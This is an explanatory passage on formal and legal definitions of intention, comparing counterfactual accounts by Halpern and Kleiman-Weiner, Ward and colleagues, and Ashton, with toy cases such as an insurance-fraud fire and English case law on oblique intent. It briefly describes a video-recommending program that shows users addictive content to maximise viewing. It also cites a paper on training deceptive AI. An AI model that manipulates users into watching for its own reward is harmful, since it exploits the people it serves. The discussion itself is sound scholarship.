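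On the numbers alone, the payment is no more intentional than the loss of the car. Bob prefers burning to leaving by 6, so to change his decision, his desire for the payment would have to fall from 10 to 4, or his dislike of the loss rise from 3 to 9. Any difference in degree has to come from the alternatives that people imagine. Suppose Alice thinks that a decent neighbour would dislike the loss by 12. Such a neighbour would have left the garage alone, so she concludes that the car burned because Bob cared too little. Bob's brother thinks that 5 would be normal. A man like that would still have burned the garage, for a gain of 4, so the brother does not think the car burned because Bob cared too little.

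This is a strength of the definition as a description of how people talk. Alice and the brother could well disagree in this way about whether Bob destroyed the car intentionally. The definition also fits a finding by the philosopher Edouard Machery, which Quillien and German cite. People say that a customer who pays a dollar extra for an extra-large drink pays it intentionally, although paying more was not his goal. Bob similarly accepts the loss of the car in pursuing his goal. The comparison is imperfect because the customer has to pay the dollar to get the drink, whereas Bob gains nothing from ruining the car.

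However, this dependence on the judge's standards is a fault in an account of what Bob intends, because his intention is supposed to be a fact about him. The definition also covers only outcomes that happen. If the insurer refuses to pay, Bob's desire has caused no payment, so the definition cannot count the payment as intended. Ashton's requirement that intent be independent of success rules out such an account, as do the gumball ratings, which changed with the machine while the girl's state of mind stayed the same. Quillien and German can reply that they set out to explain the adverb "intentionally", and their evidence for that explanation is good.

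A deterministic policy is compatible with this definition. The definition compares what Bob does with what he would have done had he wanted something else, and if the same attitudes always lead him to the same choice, the link from attitude to outcome is as reliable as it can be. But the policy has to depend on the attitudes. If an engineer builds a device that starts a fire whenever the insurance is in force, changing the device's values would not change what it does, and the fire depends on what the engineer wanted. For a program that learned its policy from rewards, the relevant attitudes might be those expressed in its reward function.

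A narrower test, which Quillien and German do not propose, comes closer to the intention with which Bob acts. It always compares him with a Bob who is indifferent to the outcome in question. If he were indifferent to the payment, burning the garage would be worth −4 and he would not do it, so the payment passes the test. If he were indifferent to the car, burning the garage would be worth 9 and he would still do it, so the loss of the car fails. The harm in the chairman's case also fails because he is already indifferent to it, which agrees with what most people say about his intention.

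The fire is harder to classify because Bob plainly intends it but is indifferent to it in itself. On a simple reading, it therefore fails the test, as the car does. It passes only if its value includes the value of what it leads to, which is 10 for the payment less 3 for the car, or 7. Without that 7, Bob would not strike the match, because setting the fire takes effort. To apply the test to means, we therefore have to know what Bob believes each outcome will lead to as well as what he likes.

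## Intention as the reason for choosing one policy over another

Another way to find out why Bob burned his garage is to hold his desires fixed and ask what he would do if his choice no longer affected a particular outcome. He would have no reason to burn the garage if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still have one if Alice's car were going to burn anyway. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases its definition of intention on this comparison. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

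The comparison covers means as well as ends. Bob is indifferent to the fire in itself, but if a fire were guaranteed, he would get the payment without the effort of starting one. We therefore don't need to work out separately what the fire is worth to him.

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues proposed a similar definition in 2015. They used influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's decisions, the chance events around them and its utility. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe it, the agent's intention is a set of points in the graph such that, if all of them were fixed, some other action would be at least as good for the agent. The set includes only the points needed to meet this condition.

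The 2015 study also asked people about trolley problems, in which pulling a lever saves people on a main track but kills a man on a side track. More people approved of pulling the lever when it saved more lives, or when it saved the agent's brother rather than a stranger. This is evidence that people consider an agent's utility when they judge whether an act is permissible, but it supports the definition of intention only indirectly.

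### Affecting a variable and bringing about a value

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first define intended actions. An agent intends an action if it performs the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to be better. Someone having an epileptic seizure has no alternative and so does not intend the seizure. They treat Davidson's climber the same way, because by the time his grip loosens he can no longer choose to hold on. Louis would have preferred not to hit the pedestrian, so he did not intend to run the pedestrian over.

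Outcomes are harder, because the rough idea fails in two kinds of case. In one, a doctor performs a dangerous operation on a patient with lung cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor would not have operated if the operation had made no difference to whether the patient lived, but he did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore distinguish intending to affect a variable, such as whether the patient lives, from intending to bring about one of its values.

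The other difficulty arises when an agent has more than one sufficient reason. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Each death is worth 50 to him and going to jail is worth −200. He puts the chance of jail at 10 per cent, so planting the bomb is worth 50 + 50 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, and Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. The same holds with the names reversed. On the rough idea, he therefore intends neither death, although he wants both. He would refrain only if both deaths were certain without the bomb, because doing nothing would then be worth 100.

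Their definition deals with this by considering sets of variables. An agent intends to affect a variable by an action if the variable belongs to some set that meets two conditions:

- If every variable in the set were certain to take the value it takes under the action, some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent.
- No smaller set, made by removing variables from this one, would have the same effect.

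The modeller chooses the reference set of alternatives. For Louis, the set containing both deaths meets the conditions, so he intends to affect both. If he gained 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, guaranteeing Rufus's death would be enough. Sibella's death would then be an unnecessary member of the larger set, and so a side effect.

To intend to bring about a particular value of a variable, the agent must intend to affect the variable and consider that value a possible result of the action, and no other possible value can have a higher expected utility. The doctor meets these conditions for the patient's survival, even if the patient dies.

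Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that their definition can sound odd when success is unlikely. It implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, whereas most people would say that she hopes to. They also conjecture that determining what an agent intends is intractable in general, because there are so many sets to check, but the calculation is manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

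### From actions to policies

Ward and colleagues keep the idea of a set with no unnecessary members, but apply it to policies and to particular settings. Their example is a spy who sends signals to enemy submarines to lead them into minefields. He follows a single policy, but he intends a submarine to go east when the minefield is to the east and west when it is to the west. If a submarine does not receive the signal and wanders into the minefield by chance, the spy does not intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever he did.

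Take an agent that follows a policy *π*, and an outcome that this policy produces in a particular setting. On their Definition 6, we can find out whether the agent intentionally causes the outcome as follows:

1. Take an alternative policy *π′* from the reference set, which contains policies the agent could have followed instead.
2. Choose a set of variables *Y* that includes the one whose outcome is in question. For each variable in *Y*, choose some settings. For the variable in question, these must include the setting we are asking about.
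3. Imagine that the agent follows *π′*, but that each variable in *Y* still takes the value it would have taken under *π* in the settings chosen for it. In all other settings it obeys its usual equation. Ward and colleagues call this a contextual intervention.
4. Check whether *π′* is now at least as good as *π* originally was. In symbols, E[*U* under *π*] ≤ E[*U* under *π′* with *Y* fixed], where E stands for expected utility.
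5. Check that nothing in the choice was unnecessary. The inequality must fail if we remove any variable from *Y* or any setting from those chosen.

If some choice passes both checks, the agent intentionally causes the outcome. The inequality means that *π* has no advantage over *π′* once the outcomes in *Y* are certain, so securing those outcomes was the agent's reason for choosing *π*. All the calculations use the agent's own model of the world.

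An agent intends an outcome if it belongs to at least one such set. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and who also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 7. If she were guaranteed one benefit without donating, keeping her money would be worth 4, which is less than donating. If she were guaranteed any two, it would be worth 8, which is more. Each benefit belongs to some pair, so she intends all three. Being on the mailing list never affects whether she would donate, so it is a side effect.

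### The payment, the fire and the car

The garage model has one setting, in which Bob can either burn the garage, for a utility of 6, or leave it alone. The table gives the utility of leaving it alone when different outcomes are guaranteed.

| Guaranteed outcome | Utility of leaving | At least 6? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| The insurance is paid | 10 | Yes |
| The garage is destroyed | 10 | Yes |
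| There is a fire | 7 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | −3 | No |
| The insurance is paid and the car is destroyed | 7 | Yes, but the payment alone is enough |

So Bob intends the payment. He also intends the fire and the destruction of the garage, because guaranteeing either would get him the payment without any effort. A guaranteed fire yields less than a ruined garage because it also reaches the car. He does not intend the loss of the car, because guaranteeing that loss alone makes leaving worse, and it is unnecessary in every larger set of guaranteed outcomes. Ward and colleagues' definition covers direct intent, so it leaves open whether the law should hold Bob responsible for the car on other grounds.

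Now suppose Bob has a grudge against Alice, so the loss of her car adds *v* to his utility instead of subtracting 3. Burning is then worth 10 + *v* − 1, or 9 + *v*. With the payment guaranteed, leaving is worth 10, which is at least as good as burning if *v* is no more than 1. So if *v* is 0.5, Bob welcomes the loss of the car but does not intend it. If *v* is 2, burning is worth 11. Leaving is worth 10 if only the payment is guaranteed, 2 if only the loss of the car is guaranteed, and 12 if both are. Both guarantees are needed to make leaving at least as good as burning, so Bob intends both outcomes.

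The threshold is 1 because the trouble of setting the fire lowers Bob's utility by 1. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would set the fire to destroy the car only if he valued its loss at more than 1.

An agent can also intend a small benefit if it changes which policy the agent chooses. If setting the fire cost 11 and the loss of the car were worth 2, burning would be worth 1, and Bob would not do it for the payment alone. With the loss of the car guaranteed, leaving would be worth 2, more than burning, so he would intend the loss. The definition thus correctly distinguishes a benefit that affects Bob's choice from one that does not, even though he foresees and likes both.

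### A viewer who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues also use the example of a program that recommends videos and earns a utility of 1 whenever the user watches. Half the users want comedy and half want drama, and all of them watch any video that matches their taste or is addictive. If the program shows everyone addictive videos, its expected utility is 1.

Compare this with a policy of always showing comedy, which would earn 0.5. If people who want drama were certain to watch anyway, always showing comedy would also earn 1. So the program intentionally causes those people to watch. A comparison with always showing drama gives the same result for people who want comedy. (Matching each person's taste would earn 1 too, and a comparison with that policy alone would reveal no intended outcome, which is a problem for agents with equally good policies.)

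Now suppose that some users fall asleep with the app running, and that this counts as watching. A sleeping user watches under every policy, so guaranteeing that she watches changes nothing. We can therefore always remove the setting in which she is asleep from the set, and the program does not intentionally cause her to watch.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of bringing about a value gives a different answer. Suppose an ordinary viewing earns the program 1 and a night of videos playing to a sleeping user earns it 5. The program intends to affect how long people watch, and a whole night is the best result it considers possible. Under their definition, it therefore intends to bring about a whole night of viewing, even though it cannot influence whether that happens. It does not intend to bring about an ordinary viewing, even though that was its reason for choosing the policy. Ward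 and colleagues reject the definition because they think the program intends the ordinary viewing and not the whole night.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggested that for uncertain actions it may make sense to consider all reasonably good outcomes, rather than only the best one. This could restore the ordinary viewing as an intended outcome, but it would not exclude the whole night. The problem is in how they choose among a variable's values, and it does not affect their definition of intending to affect a variable. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent that meets this definition also meets their own, because it intentionally causes the variable to take its value in at least one setting.

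### Intending an outcome and causing it

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. "Actual cause" is a technical term from work by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The simplest test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. This test fails if Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she had not. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

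Halpern and Pearl solve this by holding other facts fixed while imagining that the cause did not happen. Billy did not throw, and if we hold that fixed and imagine that Suzy did not throw either, the bottle survives. One event is an actual cause of another if both happened, the first contains nothing superfluous, and changing the first would change the second with some set of actual facts held fixed. That set can be empty, which gives the simple test.

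The proof relies on the requirement that no setting be unnecessary. If the alternative policy would have produced the same outcome in a given setting, guaranteeing the outcome there would seem to add nothing, so we could remove the setting. If we can't remove it, the alternative policy must have led to something else, so the agent's decision changed the outcome. Ward and colleagues conclude that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same under every policy.

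That conclusion is too strong, because an outcome can become necessary to the set once we fix something else. Suppose Bob's cousin will burn the garage if Bob does not, and will then demand 5 of the insurance money. The payment comes either way. Burning the garage himself still gives Bob 6, while leaving it to his cousin gives him 10 − 3 − 5 = 2. Consider what leaving is worth under different guarantees:

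- If only the payment is guaranteed, the cousin still acts, and leaving is worth 2.
- If only the cousin's inaction is guaranteed, there is no fire and no payment, and leaving is worth 0.
- If both are guaranteed, leaving is worth 10.

The set needs both members, so on Definition 6 Bob intentionally causes the payment, even though he would have been paid under either policy. The link to actual causation still holds, because with the cousin's inaction held fixed, Bob would not have been paid unless he had acted. But the simple test fails, as it does for Suzy. The verdict is reasonable, since Bob burns the garage to be paid without having to share the money.

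The theorem is about the agent's model, which may be wrong. If Bob's cover has lapsed without his knowledge, his decision causes a payment in his model but not in the world. Now suppose Bob thinks the insurer has an 80 per cent chance of paying. Burning is then worth 4, and leaving would be worth 8 if we guaranteed the payment in only those settings where the insurer pays. So he intentionally causes the payment in those settings. If the insurer turns out to refuse, he has caused no payment, but he still chose his policy in order to be paid. Ward and colleagues therefore hold that their definition meets Ashton's requirement that intent not depend on success.

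### What the causal graph can settle

The graph alone can show that an outcome was not intended. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome, and from the outcome to its utility. Conversely, they prove that for any graph with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the outcome intended.

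If Bob did not care about Alice's car, no arrow would lead from the car to his utility, and we could conclude from the graph alone that he did not intend its loss. In the garage model he does care, so a path runs from his decision through the fire and the car to his utility. We therefore need the model's numbers as well as its graph to conclude that he did not intend the loss.

The same condition applies to instrumental control incentives, which Everitt and colleagues defined in 2021. To find one, we keep an optimal policy but give a single variable the value it would have had under a different decision. If this changes the agent's expected utility for every optimal policy, the agent has an incentive to control that variable. The agent would care how it affected the variable if it could choose that effect separately from its other effects.

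Bob has such an incentive for the payment, since burning the garage without being paid would give him −4 instead of 6. He also has one for the car, since he would get 9 if he could burn the garage and still have the car as it would be without the fire. So his incentive is to save the car, though he does nothing to prevent its loss and does not intend it. An incentive to control a variable means that its value affects the agent's payoff, whereas an intention concerns the value for which the agent chose its policy.

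Ward and colleagues regard the shared condition as a key result connecting intention with instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. *Towards Responsible AI* likewise lists their work as modelling intentions as instrumental goals. But the condition determines only which graphs make intentions and incentives possible. In a particular model, an agent can have the incentive without the intention, as with Bob and the car.

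### Which alternatives count

The definitions compare the agent's policy with those in a reference set, so which outcomes count as intended can depend on which policies the set contains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man choosing between two jobs. Either would earn him $1,000, which has a utility of 5 for him, and working lowers his utility by 1. One job would also impress his girlfriend, which adds 3, and the other would please his parents, which adds 2. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway.

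Including every alternative in the comparison can also give the wrong answer. In another of their examples, a philanthropist named Daniel values each school and each clinic he supports at 1, and running any program costs him 1. One program supports five schools and four clinics, and the other supports two schools and five clinics. He chooses the first, which is worth 8. If five schools were guaranteed, the second program would be worth 9, so he intends to support the schools. If four clinics were guaranteed, no alternative would be worth 8, so he does not intend to support the clinics. Comparing his choice only with doing nothing gives the natural answer that he intends both.

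Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing the agent's action with a default, such as doing nothing, and sometimes also with what society regards as the moral choice. Suppose an agent could either save one man or save two others and get his new shoes dirty, and he saves the one. If we compare this only with doing nothing, we find that he intends to save the man. We find that he also intends to keep his shoes clean only if we include saving the two in the comparison.

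If intentions are reasons for choosing one thing over another, we should expect them to depend partly on the alternatives. "Why did you take this job?" is a different question from "Why did you take this job and not the other one?", and Peet's contrastive intentions have the same structure. But a court asking whether Bob intended to collect the insurance needs a single answer. Suppose Bob could have burned the garage carefully, sparing the car at a total effort of 5 instead of 1. The careful fire would be worth 5 to him, so he still prefers the careless one. If the careful fire is the only alternative we consider, he intends to save himself effort and does not intend to be paid. If we also consider the option of leaving the garage alone, he does intend to be paid, but the definition does not require the modeller to include that option.

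### Which variables and settings count

The modeller also chooses the variables, and this choice can change what the agent counts as intending. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops before reaching the five people only because it hits the man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and his death, an agent who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the agent intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the single-variable model appropriate for an agent who cannot imagine the man being hit and surviving. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the problem of closeness.

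Whether an agent intends its own end can also depend on which variables the model includes. In an example that Sander Beckers suggested to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. The grades and the job each have a utility of 10 for her, and studying has a utility of −1. If the grades were guaranteed, she would get the job without studying, so she would not study. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study for the grades. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, she therefore intends the grades but not the job, even though the job alone would have been reason enough to study. They repair the example by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades. The accomplishment and the job then form a set with no unnecessary members, so she intends the job. Definition 6 also requires a set with no unnecessary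 members, so it faces the same difficulty.

The definition can also fail to count a means as intended. Suppose Bob enjoys striking matches, so that lighting the fire adds 1 to his utility instead of subtracting 1. Burning the car is now worth 8. If the payment is guaranteed, leaving the car alone is worth 10, so he still intends the payment. If the fire is guaranteed, leaving is worth only 7, because the car is destroyed anyway and he misses the thrill of lighting the fire. Also guaranteeing the payment or the loss of the car changes nothing, since both already follow from the fire. He therefore intends the payment but not the fire, although he can be paid only if there is a fire. In this model, the definition violates the consistency of means and ends, which Ward and colleagues say it respects. Adding a separate variable for the thrill fixes this, as a variable for the sense of accomplishment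 did in the student example.

How the settings are divided can also affect which outcomes count as intentional, even when it should not. Suppose a senior clerk handles 70 per cent of insurance claims and a junior clerk handles the rest, and both always pay. If Bob were guaranteed payment only when the senior clerk had his claim, leaving would be worth 7, which beats 6. With only the junior clerk, it would be worth 3. The senior clerk's settings are therefore enough on their own, and on Definition 6 Bob intentionally causes the payment only if she handles his claim. If ten clerks shared the work equally, any six would be enough, so every clerk would belong to some group of six and Bob would intentionally cause the payment in every case. The definition is at fault, because Bob's reasons are the same throughout. A modeller can avoid the problem by merging settings whose differences don't matter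 to the agent.

### One decision, and whose it is

Ward and colleagues allow only one decision in a model and leave models with several decisions to future work. That one decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a Markov decision process, so the limit is less restrictive than it sounds. Buying petrol on Monday and starting the fire on Friday can then be parts of one choice, which is why they count Ashton's requirement of commitment as met. But their definition does not cover Bob if he buys the petrol and then makes a new decision on Friday.

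It is also unclear in what sense a trained program chose its policy, since training produced that policy. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition to exclude accidental misleading from deception, but assesses intent at the level of design, where an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. That may be the right test for responsibility, but it identifies the designer's reason for building the program, which can differ from what the policy achieves by the program's own measure of utility.

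The 2026 paper also reduces the definition to whether the agent would have chosen differently had the outcome been guaranteed. This test is close to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rough initial idea, and it fails for Louis, who would have planted the bomb even if one of his two victims had been certain to die. The paper calls the definition behavioural rather than mentalistic. That description fits Definition 6, which depends on the agent's beliefs and utility, less well than it fits a second version by Ward and colleagues, which is based on whether an agent changes its policy when outcomes are guaranteed.

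### Outcomes beyond the agent's control

Some philosophers argue that people can intend things they believe to be outside their control, such as what another person will do. Suppose Alice wants her estranged sister to come to her wedding. The decision is her sister's, and Alice expects her to refuse. But Alice sends an invitation, avoids dates when her sister will be abroad and turns down a venue her sister can't reach. Her behaviour passes Bratman's tests, so if an intention is whatever plays the role those tests describe in a person's thinking, Alice intends her sister to come.

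Definition 6 allows Alice to intend her sister's visit even if she cannot secure it and thinks it unlikely. She needs only to consider it possible that her sister will come if invited and stay away otherwise. The definition does rule out intending the weather to be fine while believing that nothing one does could affect it. This limit is plausible even if intentions are defined by their role in planning, because there would be no means to look for and no conflicting plans to avoid.

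An example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt is harder to accommodate. A driver is coasting downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction. He is ready to steer or brake but never needs to. Suppose he intends to reach the bottom, and his alternative to staying alert is dozing at the wheel. He arrives safely under both policies unless the car drifts, in which case he arrives safely only if he is alert. On Definition 6, he therefore intentionally causes his safe arrival only in settings where the car drifts, yet he has the same intention whether or not it does.

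This is defensible as an account of what the driver intentionally causes, because his alertness makes no difference when the car runs straight. But what he intends should not depend on whether the car drifts. A defender of the definition could say that he intends to arrive if there is any setting in his model in which he intentionally causes his arrival. The driver then has the same intention on every trip. Likewise, Bob intends to be paid even if the insurer refuses, and the recommender intends its users to watch even though it does not intentionally cause the sleeping user to watch.

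## When a foreseen side effect counts as intended

Bob's reasons for burning his garage do not include the loss of Alice's car, so accounts that base intention on reasons imply that he does not intend that loss. This answer is harder to accept when the side effect is a death. Suppose a man plants a bomb on an aircraft he owns so that he can claim the insurance. He would be content if the passengers survived, but he knows that they will die if the bomb explodes. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies two definitions of intention to this case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's and the earlier one by Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues. Under both, the owner intends the insurance payment but not the deaths.

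The argument that he intends the deaths rests on his certainty that they will happen. Someone who takes a risk can hope that the harm will not happen, but the owner cannot. He chose a future with both the money and the deaths over one with neither. Ashton adds the practical concern that if only aims counted, anyone accused of a serious crime could claim to have been aiming at something else.

The argument from certainty also applies to harmless effects. A commuter driving to work is certain that she will wear down her tyres, but it sounds odd to say that she intends to. A defender can reply that it sounds odd only because nobody has reason to ask about her tyres. A defender could instead count only harmful side effects as intended, which would fit Knobe's finding that people call harms intentional more readily than benefits. But then whether an agent intends an effect no longer depends on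 the agent's mind alone.

### How the law draws the line

The present English rule comes from *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. The defendant lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the child's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. But in English law a killing is murder if the killer intended to cause really serious injury, so the jury had to decide whether he had intended that without wanting it. The trial judge told the jury they could find intention if the defendant realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

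Under the rule in Woollin, jurors may find that a defendant intended a result he did not want only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that he appreciated this. In the 1970s the same court had upheld the murder conviction of a woman who burned down a rival's house and killed the children inside, although the trial judge had asked the jury only whether she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. Under the stricter Woollin rule, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team might not be guilty of murder, because he probably did not foresee that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn, who gave the leading judgment, accepted this because manslaughter can also carry a life sentence.

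Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". The direction to juries is weaker, because it sets out when they cannot find intention but not when they must. Lawyers still disagree over whether jurors who are sure that the result was virtually certain, and that the defendant foresaw this, could decide that the defendant did not intend it.

The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal law, separates purpose from knowledge instead of stretching "intention" to cover both. As Ashton quotes it, a person causes a result purposely if it is his "conscious object" to cause it, and knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it. The aircraft owner destroys the plane purposely and kills the passengers knowingly. German law treats both as intent, but of different degrees. A textbook example from German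 law resembles Bob's case. A man sets fire to his farm for the insurance, sure that his paralysed grandmother will die upstairs and sorry about it because he is fond of her. Her death falls under the second degree, because he knows it will happen but does not aim at it.

The rule in Woollin has a strange result when a plan is unlikely to work. If the bomb has a 1 per cent chance of exploding, the deaths are far from certain, so jurors could not find that the owner intended them even if the bomb went off. In 1993 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed a wording under which a person also intends a result outside his purpose if he knows it would normally follow "if he were to succeed in his purpose of causing some other result". The owner can succeed only if the bomb explodes, and the explosion would kill everyone, so under this wording he intends the deaths.

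The legal scholar J. C. Smith pointed out that this wording could fail to cover a man like Woollin, who threw the child to vent his anger. Venting anger is not aimed at causing a result, so there is no result he could succeed in causing. Under this wording, he would not have intended to hurt the child badly even if he had been certain that he would.

### Ashton's conditions

Ashton turns the legal material into conditions that one could check for a computer program as well as for a person. An agent directly intends a result of its action if it meets four conditions:

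1. It could have chosen a different action.
2. It can observe the result or infer it.
3. By its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
4. Either it aims at or desires the result, or some other available action was, by its own estimate, less likely to cause the result.

Under a further definition, which covers means, an agent that directly intends an end also directly intends any result of its actions that is necessary for that end.

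An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it intends some other result through its action and is almost certain, when it acts, of at least one of the following:

- The action will also cause the side effect.
- The action and the intended result together will cause the side effect.

Under these definitions, Bob directly intends the payment as his aim, and the fire and the ruined garage as means to it. He obliquely intends the loss of the car, because he is certain the fire will reach it.

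However, the second half of the fourth condition undermines this result. Leaving the garage alone was less likely to destroy the car, so Bob meets all four conditions for directly intending its loss. The commuter likewise counts as directly intending to wear down her tyres, because she could have walked. This leaves almost no side effects for oblique intent to cover. Ashton defends the condition as a description of how courts reason, since someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head cannot credibly deny meaning to harm him. But that inference is convincing because nothing else explains the shot, whereas the insurance money explains why Bob struck the match.

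He later suggests a counterfactual test, under which an agent aims at a result if it would have acted differently had the action been unable to produce that result. Bob would not burn the garage if doing so could not get him paid, but he would still burn it if the fire could not harm the car. By this test, then, Bob aims at the payment but not at the loss of the car. The test fails for agents with more than one sufficient reason to act, such as Louis with his two victims.

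### Two probabilities

The alternatives in the definition of oblique intent correspond to two probabilities, that of the side effect given the act and that of the side effect given both the act and the intended result. These can be far apart, as with the unreliable bomb. They also differ for a surgeon who tries an operation with a 1 per cent chance of success on a patient who would otherwise live for a few more months.

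| Act | Side effect | Probability given the act | Probability given the act and its success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a reliable bomb | The passengers die | 100% | 100% |
| Planting a bomb with a 1% chance of exploding | The passengers die | 1% | 100% |
| Burning the garage | Alice's car is destroyed | 100% | 100% |
| Operating with a 1% chance of success | The patient dies in surgery | 99% | 0% |

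The rule in Woollin uses the probability of the side effect given the act, while the Law Commission's wording uses its probability given that the agent achieves his aim. Under Ashton's definition, a high enough value of either is sufficient, so the owner of the unreliable bomb obliquely intends the deaths. But if 99 per cent counts as almost certain, the surgeon also obliquely intends the death he is trying to prevent, unless the definition makes an exception for him.

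Ashton also defines oblique intent using a causal graph of the aircraft case. The bomb causes the explosion, which separately causes the payment and the deaths, and each step can fail by chance. The modeler first identifies the results the agent directly intends, using a definition such as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, and then picks a threshold *C* between 0 and 1. For an act *a* and an intended result *Y*, the agent obliquely intends a side effect *X* if P(*X* | *a*) > *C* or P(*X* | *a*, *Y*) > *C*. Ashton's unreliable bomb has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, so the probability of the deaths is 0.015 given the act alone and 1 given the act and the payment.

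The second step doesn't use the agent's utility, so nobody has to establish how much the agent minded the side effect. It also covers effects that nobody would ask about. For example, the aircraft owner, who would otherwise have gone shopping, obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton concedes sounds slightly strange. A patient who has a tooth out obliquely intends the pain, whereas Rao and Georgeff designed their logic so that the patient need not intend it.

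The threshold matters only if the agent is uncertain. In the garage model every probability is 0 or 1, so any threshold gives the same answer. An agent with a deterministic policy and complete foresight obliquely intends every effect of its action that it does not directly intend, so oblique intent can't distinguish among that agent's side effects.

The formulas even include outcomes that the agent does not cause. Suppose a scrapyard was going to crush Alice's car that night whatever Bob did. The car's destruction then has a probability of 1 given that he burns the garage, so it counts as obliquely intended. Or suppose only one of the insurer's clerks approves claims. Given that Bob is paid, she must have been on duty, so her being on duty also counts as obliquely intended, although he has no influence over the rota. Ashton's verbal definition avoids both mistakes by requiring the act, alone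 or with the intended result, to cause the side effect. The formulas would avoid them too if they required that some alternative action would make the side effect less likely.

### Acting to avoid the harm

Smith argued that a person does not intend a result when his whole purpose is to avoid it. In his example, taken from a speech by the judge Lord Goff, a father is trapped in the attic of a burning house with his two daughters, who are too frightened to jump. He throws one of them to the crowd below, knowing that the fall may badly injure her, and she dies. Even if he had thought her death virtually certain, it would be absurd to say he intended it, since he threw her to save her life.

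The Law Commission's wording correctly implies that the father does not obliquely intend his daughter's death, because she would have lived if he had succeeded. Ashton's graph version reaches the same result by excluding from side effects any variable that the agent directly intends to affect. The father directly intends to affect whether his daughter lives, so he cannot obliquely intend her death. The same exception applies to the surgeon.

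But if the fall is certain to break her bones, the father obliquely intends serious injury under both versions, because she would be injured even if he succeeded in keeping her alive. In England, an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder. He would still intend the injury if the model used one variable for whether she is unhurt, injured or dead. He would then intend to affect that variable, so none of its values could be a side effect. Since "injured" is the best value he considers possible, he would intend it directly under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition.

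The father therefore seems to be innocent for some reason other than a lack of intent. Ashton reaches a similar conclusion about surgeons, who harm their patients knowingly and perhaps even as a means of curing them. He thinks that some situations may be outside the scope of any theory of intent, and that the law needs separate defences for them, such as necessity.

### The principle of double effect

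The principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, takes the opposite view of side effects. It permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if three conditions hold. The act must not be wrong in itself. The agent must intend the good effect and not intend the bad one, either as an end or as a means. The good effect must be important enough to justify the bad one, which the agent must try to limit.

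A doctor who gives a dying patient enough morphine to stop her pain, knowing that it will shorten her life, may meet all three conditions. Another doctor who gives the same dose in order to kill the patient and so end her pain fails the second condition. Both doctors can be equally certain that the patient will die, so on this view foreseeing a death differs morally from intending it even when the death is inevitable.

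One reason to accept the difference is that the doctors would act differently if the pain stopped and the patient lived. The first doctor would have achieved what he wanted, while the second would have a reason to give her more, because only the second doctor's plan requires her death. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences, reply that the patient dies in both cases. The philosopher Robert Holmes objects that the principle is far too elastic in war, because people can describe almost any harm as an unintended side effect of a military aim.

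The principle of double effect does not excuse the aircraft owner, though. Even if he does not intend the deaths, an insurance payment cannot justify them, and the fraud is wrong in itself. The same is true of Bob, who commits fraud and destroys his neighbour's car for money. A supporter of the principle can condemn both men without claiming they intended the side effects.

The two approaches differ more when the aim is good. Under the rule in Woollin, jurors could find that the first doctor intended to kill his patient if he was virtually certain the morphine would. English courts have nevertheless protected such doctors. In the 1957 trial of Dr John Bodkin Adams, the judge accepted that a doctor who intends only to relieve pain does not commit murder if the drugs also shorten the patient's life.

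### When the harm is too close to the means

Double effect works only if we can separate the means from the harm. The aircraft owner may say he intended to blow up the plane but not to kill the people in it. Yet blowing up a plane full of people in mid-air is barely distinct from killing them. If he can intend one without the other, it seems anyone can describe their means narrowly enough to leave out the harm. This is the problem of closeness, which arose earlier for the man on the looping trolley track.

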